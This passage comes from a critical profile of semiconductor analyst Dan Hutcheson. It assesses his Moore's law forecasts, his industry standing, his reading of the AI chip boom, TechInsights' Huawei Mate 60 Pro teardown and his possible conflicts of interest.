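Two of his other forecasts did better. He expected copper to replace aluminium in chip wiring, and it did, though IBM announced in September 1997 that it had solved the main problems, so the forecast was not a risky one. He also said that three-dimensional transistors would make little progress in the market over the next ten years, and he was right. In 2012, Intel began selling chips whose transistors stand up from the silicon like fins. His objection had been that there was no cheap way to grow the crystal needed for a second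 layer of transistors, which suggests that he was thinking of stacked transistors. Fins do not need a second layer.

### Has the economic limit arrived?

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead and that chips would no longer keep getting cheaper. Within days Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, said the law was alive and well. Both had a commercial interest in the question, since Huang was defending the price of his graphics cards and Gelsinger was promoting an expensive plan to rebuild Intel's manufacturing.

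Hutcheson had already faced the question in 2018, when EUV machines were about to enter production at more than $100 million each. To track the cost of lithography, he took the smallest square a machine could print, counted how many would fit on a wafer, and divided the lithography cost by that number. The result had fallen for decades, but it was about to jump with EUV. Chipmakers were ordering the machines anyway, and he decided that his method was at fault. It ignored better yields and faster production, and it assumed that EUV would print every layer of the chip, when chipmakers planned to use it on only a few.

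These are reasonable corrections, and chipmakers did adopt EUV. But their EUV orders showed only that they expected to make money. A fab can profit from a more expensive transistor if customers will pay extra for a faster chip or one that uses less power, so the orders are consistent with both Huang's complaint and Hutcheson's optimism.

His other main evidence, the falling average price of a transistor, has a similar weakness. He divided the industry's revenue by the number of transistors it made, and in his 2006 tables memory chips account for about nine-tenths of the transistors made in 2000. (The counts are rough, since in some later years the tables show more transistors in memory chips than in all chips combined.) The average therefore mostly follows the price of memory, and could keep falling even if the transistors in processors got more expensive.

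Chips are still gaining transistors. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. AMD spreads them over 12 pieces of silicon, made at the 2- and 3-nanometre nodes and joined in one package. In about 1997, Hutcheson named this kind of assembly as one of the ways to keep Moore's law going. But joining the pieces does not make any of them cheaper, so the total is weak evidence of what a transistor costs.

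Fixed costs matter more than they used to. SemiAnalysis estimates that a set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and a complex new design hundreds of millions. If the masks cost $30 million, they add $30 to each chip for a company that sells a million and $3,000 for one that sells 10,000. A company that sells few chips can therefore reach the economic limit years before one that sells many.

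Large buyers could settle the matter with Hutcheson's 40 percent rule. If a wafer at a new node costs 50 percent more than one at the last node, it needs 1.5 times as many working transistors to keep the cost per transistor the same, and about 2.1 times as many to cut it by 30 percent. But chipmakers do not publish their cost per wafer, and the prices they charge include a profit that rises when capacity is scarce, as it has been during the AI boom.

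His claims are harder to judge because he has used two definitions of the law. He calls himself a purist, for whom it means twice the transistors in the same area every two years, with the area costing at most 30 percent more. A single node with too small a gain would fail that test. In 2018 he admitted that he often slipped into a broader definition, which adds energy efficiency, speed and the growing value of networks, and which he thought was more likely to last. That version would also be very hard to disprove, since something on the list is always improving. He has been right that physics would not stop the industry on the dates people named. It is unproven whether the strict, economic version still holds for processors, and his averages can't show that it does.

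Business models did change, but without the permanent rise in cost per bit that was supposed to cause it. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Interview Veteran Chip Industry Analyst Dan Hutcheson Looks Ahead*, he said that many companies began to fall behind once the industry measured its features in nanometres, because the technical problems multiplied. In 2018 he recalled that he had expected rising costs to make chipmakers share fabs since 1990, although in 1997 his firm still doubted that the giants would give theirs up. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make processors in volume at the most advanced nodes, and most other designers use their fabs. The industry is still some way from having a single factory, but it is much closer than it was in the early 2000s.

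## What does his standing in the industry and the press rest on?

Hutcheson's best-documented honour is for marketing, not research. On 17 January 2012, SEMI gave him its thirteenth annual Bob Graham Award at its Industry Strategy Symposium in Half Moon Bay, California. Graham was on Intel's founding team and later helped establish Applied Materials and Novellus. According to SEMI (2012), the award is for marketing programmes that make customers more satisfied and help the equipment and materials industry grow.

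Industry peers nominate candidates for the award, and a committee from SEMI's sales and marketing council, which includes past winners, chooses among them. The rules in SEMI's *A Symbol of Marketing and Sales Excellence* bar self-nomination and require at least three years of results. Most winners sold machines or materials, but Hutcheson sold information to the people who sold those products. The committee cited his research services, databases, consulting, newsletter and book, but did not mention how accurate his forecasts were.

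His father had won the same award ten years earlier for his databases. TechInsights quotes SEMI as honouring Dan for "empowering executives with tremendous strategic and tactical marketing value", but the nearly identical phrase in SEMI's citation omits "tremendous". SEMI has also listed him as a member of the award committee, alongside people from ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, all companies that his firm rates or ranks. The award is good evidence that the industry values him, but companies in the industry are also his customers.

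### The newsletter, the book and the archive

Hutcheson started *The Chip Insider* in 1998 as an e-mail to subscribers, when market research still came on paper. In *25th Anniversary Issue of The Chip Insider. Why China will fail*, he recalled that he wanted to write openly about what suppliers and customers could not say to each other.

His first big subject was the 300-millimetre wafer. Chipmakers had planned the larger size in an upturn four years earlier, and their middle managers were still demanding machines for it, even though the Asian financial crisis had begun and the chipmakers no longer intended to buy. Suppliers could hardly tell their customers they were being unreasonable, so he did it in his newsletter. By his account, the demands subsided, and the head of SEMI-SEMATECH told him he was the "most powerful person" in the industry. The crisis gave chipmakers plenty of reason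 to back down anyway, so it is hard to say how much the newsletter contributed.

An issue usually has an essay on recent news and a closing quotation, and some also have a business maxim or a book recommendation. One maxim distinguishes a network, which becomes more valuable as users join, from an ecosystem, which becomes more valuable as suppliers and developers build for it. His book, *Maxims of Hi-Tech*, offers similar rules for the technology business. SEMI calls it *Maxims of Tech* and describes it as an account of how the industry's leaders innovated.

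He has also interviewed many executives, and the Chip History Center publishes some of the videos. SEMI praised the center's interview with Bill Tobey, who conceived the wafer stepper, a lithography machine that prints a wafer one small area at a time. The interviews preserve the memories of people who built the industry, but they are friendly conversations and can't replace a critical history. The center also keeps some of Hutcheson's own talks, including *The Shifting Winds of Power*, from SEMI's January 2008 symposium.

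According to TechInsights' biography, Hutcheson also advised the White House Council of Economic Advisers on innovation, taught invited courses at Stanford on manufacturing economics and the economics of the internet, and sat on the advisory board of the University of California, Berkeley's extension school. TechInsights credits him with helping the school avoid wasting millions and become profitable. The biography also lists two patents and senior membership in the IEEE, a professional society for engineers.

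SEMI's records independently confirm the 2012 award. The biography gives no dates or patent numbers for its other claims, and it does not name the administration he advised. Patents are public records, so a number would be enough to check the patent claim. Only someone at Berkeley could say how much his advice helped the school.

### How he read the AI boom

On 9 January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hutcheson (2023) named cars rather than AI as the successor to smartphones in driving chip sales, in *New Perspectives in Semiconductors*. He estimated that an electric car has about seven times the chip content of one with a combustion engine, and he put long-term growth in chip sales at 7 percent a year.

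By June he had noticed the change. Nvidia had just published startling results, and Marvell, which makes networking chips, had said "AI" 97 times on a call with investors. TechInsights' *AI* (2023), the newsletter's 2 June issue, asked whether the demand was hot or just hype, and Hutcheson leaned towards hot. He started from transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, which can learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data. Building a large model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but other companies could then adapt it for less than a million. That gave AI a plausible way to make money, and the work would require a great many chips.

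He was right about the demand but wrong about some of the technology. He thought transformers suited ordinary processors better than graphics chips, but they run mostly on graphics chips. He also wrote that Microsoft had bought ChatGPT, when it had only invested in OpenAI.

*The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2026* (Hutcheson, January 2026) put 2025 chip sales at $737 billion, up almost 26 percent, compared with the 23 percent TechInsights had forecast. Hutcheson also graded his five "surprises" for 2025, counting three as right, one as mixed and one as wrong. One of the three he counted as right was that electric car sales would keep growing more slowly than expected, which did not support his 2023 case for cars.

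For 2026 he gave TechInsights' forecast of 28 percent growth in chip sales and 11 percent in equipment sales. TechInsights' *Latest Blogs and Commentary* listed the chip forecast at 67 percent by April, and in June Metodiev raised it from 75 to 110 percent. On a base of $737 billion, the January forecast implies sales of about $943 billion and the June one about $1.55 trillion. Hutcheson was right that chip sales would grow, but he missed most of the increase.

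Malcolm Penn of the research firm Future Horizons was further off. He expected growth of about 12 percent and said there was not enough capacity for a trillion-dollar year (Flaherty, *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom*). In May he was still unconvinced and called the market unbalanced and fragile (van Gerven, 2026, *Today's chip boom won't last*).

Hutcheson attributed the surge to higher prices. In TechInsights' *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, from 5 August 2026, he wrote that the demand was real but that the market was growing only 11 percent in constant dollars. Metodiev's forecast fits this, because if the number of chips rises 11 percent while revenue rises 110 percent, the average chip must bring in about 89 percent more (2.10 / 1.11 = 1.89). Some of that increase comes from a shift toward more expensive chips. But revenue that depends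 on high prices can fall quickly when the shortage ends, even if customers keep buying as many chips.

Hutcheson blamed the inflation less on the shortage than on the rise of hyperscalers, the companies that run giant data centres, and on "the death of Moore's Law". The phrase is surprising because he had spent decades disputing claims that the law was dead. He guessed that chip sales would grow 15 to 25 percent a year through 2035. That range is too wide to plan a fab around, since over nine years the low end multiplies sales by about 3.5 and the high end by about 7.5.

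About a month later, in TechInsights' *Risk of an AI Bubble*, he said the bubble had already arrived. AI computing had grown from millions of dollars to more than $100 billion in ten years, while the chip industry had taken almost 40 years to pass that mark. He told readers to enjoy the bubble and prepare for the reversal, and noted that railways and the internet had survived theirs.

Fast growth is weak evidence of a bubble. By his definition, a bubble forms when speculators mistake a price trend for value, so he needed to show that buyers were paying more than AI computing was worth to them. The warning is consistent with his forecast for 2035, since an industry can crash and still grow strongly over a decade. He gave no date for the reversal, and it had not come by early November, when TechInsights was predicting 27 percent growth in the industry's capital spending for 2027.

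He has been candid about the difficulty of forecasting. In TechInsights' *Can't forecast?*, from 19 August 2026, he wrote that events over a weekend could now upset a forecast that had looked solid on Friday. He advised forecasters to react fast and take comfort in getting the direction right. Knowing the direction may be enough for an investor, but a supplier deciding how many machines to build also needs to know the size of the change.

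### Before the Huawei phone

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell certain chips or chipmaking equipment abroad. In *Govt Tech Controls & Chip Slowdown*, from about September 2022, Hutcheson argued that US restrictions on chip-design software and on sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China were part of a pattern. He urged chip companies around the world to agree on a common position and support each other. He was right about the pattern, as Washington announced much broader export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment that October.

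He had been less reliable on what Chinese fabs could do. In mid-2022 TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining machine and found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker. SMIC had announced the process in 2020, but Hutcheson admitted in *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics* that he, like many others, had not believed it was commercially feasible. Because a mining chip is small and simple, the discovery did not establish whether SMIC could make a phone processor.

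### What TechInsights found in the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. American restrictions had cut the company off from advanced chips, and it had dropped from second place among smartphone makers in 2019 to tenth. Buyers posted speed tests suggesting that the device was a very fast 5G phone, but Huawei did not say what chip it used.

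TechInsights' laboratory in Ottawa received a phone less than a week after its launch. Staff removed the epoxy around the processor, the Kirin 9000s, to expose the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than that of the older Kirin 9000. Features on it pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer.

The team then measured how closely SMIC had packed the transistors' gates and fins and the lowest layers of wiring. The spacing was tighter than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but looser than in the 5-nanometre chips TechInsights had seen, so the team classed the process as 7-nanometre. They called this version N+2 because its standard blocks of circuitry were smaller than those in SMIC's earlier N+1.

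This was strong evidence of who made the chip and how. It could not show how many good chips SMIC got from each wafer or what they cost, and those numbers determine whether a fab can supply millions of phones.

Hutcheson's comments went further than the measurements. He told Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) that the chip was a "slap in the face" to the United States, and that its message to Raimondo was "we don't need you". Another Reuters story, Goh's *Huawei's new smartphone uses more China-made parts than previous models*, quoted his estimate that more than half of the phone's silicon, perhaps two-thirds, was Chinese, up from a third two or three years earlier. He also expected the discovery to bring tighter restrictions, and the United States tightened its controls that October.

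In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Hutcheson explained to his subscribers why the chip should not have surprised them. SMIC could not buy EUV machines, but a fab can print 7-nanometre features with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as TSMC did for its first 7-nanometre process. He wrote that he was surprised by the "legions of people" who had thought this impossible or uneconomic, though he had been one of them about a year earlier.

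He judged the chip to be two to two and a half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's. Asia Financial quoted him as saying that the important thing was that China had been able to *stay* that close. He thought sanctions could backfire, because shutting the leading companies out of a large market deprives them of money for research. He argued that Japan's chipmakers had lost their lead in the 1990s only because others advanced faster.

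Raimondo drew the opposite conclusion from much the same gap. According to Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, she told CBS News in April 2024 that the chip was years behind American ones and that the controls were therefore working. She judged the controls by whether China was behind. Hutcheson's test, whether China was falling *further* behind, is better because China was already behind before the controls began.

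*Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, came closer to Hutcheson's view. It found that the controls had limited China's access to equipment for advanced chips, but that lost sales could weaken American companies over time. McGuire (2025) wanted stricter enforcement. He told Congress that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, and that the Trump administration's AI plan had called for closing loopholes in the equipment controls. His testimony also makes one of Hutcheson's marks for 2025 look generous, because Hutcheson counted as correct his prediction that the United States would stop trying to slow China with sanctions.

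Later teardowns undercut the claim "we don't need you". Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found dies made by TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Ascend is an AI processor, so this doesn't contradict what TechInsights found in the phone, but it does show that Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers for some of its most important products.

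By August 2026 SMIC had a third version of its 7-nanometre process, N+3, and Hutcheson was mocking videos that called it a shock to the West. He wrote that TechInsights had put SMIC four years behind the industry's leaders in 2023 and now put it six years behind. On those figures, SMIC had made one year's progress in three years, from matching the leaders of 2019 to matching those of 2020.

Admirers of N+3 pointed out that some of its wiring was finer than in Intel's new 18A process. Hutcheson replied that they had misunderstood how chip wiring is changing. Intel has moved the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front, so it doesn't need such fine wires there.

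By the test he used in 2023, the controls now look more effective than he allowed, because China has fallen further behind. Other problems at SMIC could also explain the delay. The damage he predicted to the leading companies is hard to see so far, because equipment sales have kept growing. They might have grown faster, though, if China had been fully open.

Huawei presented a new approach to chip design in mid-2026. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2026) called it largely a rebranding of advanced packaging, but warned that China's chip-design software could be a major disruptive force.

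### Access and independence

Reporters have good reasons to call Hutcheson. He can compare this boom with earlier ones, he has sales data going back decades, and since 2021 he has had access to a laboratory that takes apart the products in the news. He also knows the executives. In *Temperature Check* (Hutcheson, 2025), he reported from two industry gatherings that November, where suppliers told him that 2026 was "pretty much in the bag" while TSMC's C.C. Wei worried that AI was overheated. Two months later, in *SEMI ISS 2026* (Hutcheson, 2026), he called SEMI's symposium the best place to take the industry's temperature, because the senior sales and marketing people were all in one room.

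His own data show the weakness of this method. At the same event in January 2023, some forecasters expected chip sales to fall more than 20 percent. Yet Hutcheson reports in *Happenings, Comments, Questions & Answers* that weekly figures later put the bottom of the slump at the end of December. He estimated that perceptions lag turns in the market by 6 to 12 months. If so, talking to executives at industry events is a poor way to find out that a boom has ended.

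His company, TechInsights, also sells to the businesses he discusses. Its customers include equipment makers, contract chipmakers, hyperscalers and governments. Equipment makers lose sales to export controls, so his argument that sanctions deprive technology leaders of research money suits many of his clients. CSIS made a similar argument without selling to these companies, which suggests the argument has merit. Government customers have other interests, and TechInsights sells them a service for monitoring compliance and supply chains.

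China imposed sanctions on TechInsights after the Huawei teardowns, according to The Stack's *China sanctions TechInsights after Huawei chip teardowns*. The sanctions leave the company with less Chinese business to protect, and perhaps a grievance. Neither affects the measurements of a die, which a rival laboratory could repeat, but both could influence Hutcheson's opinions, such as his view that Chinese progress is boring.

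TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* describes the company's assessments of export restrictions as "independent". That description is marketing, and it does not include an explanation of how the company keeps clients from influencing its analysts. Hutcheson treats his closeness to executives as the point of the newsletter, which he founded to print what they "wanted to say but could not". This is useful to readers, but it also means he sometimes speaks for the people he covers.

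Most of his writing is for subscribers. The free summaries often break off mid-sentence, sometimes just before he gives a reason. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, for example, the public can read his estimate of how far China lags in processors, but his verdict on memory stops after "If it's memory…". Journalists and the public therefore see many of his conclusions without the evidence, and only paying clients can check all of his old forecasts.
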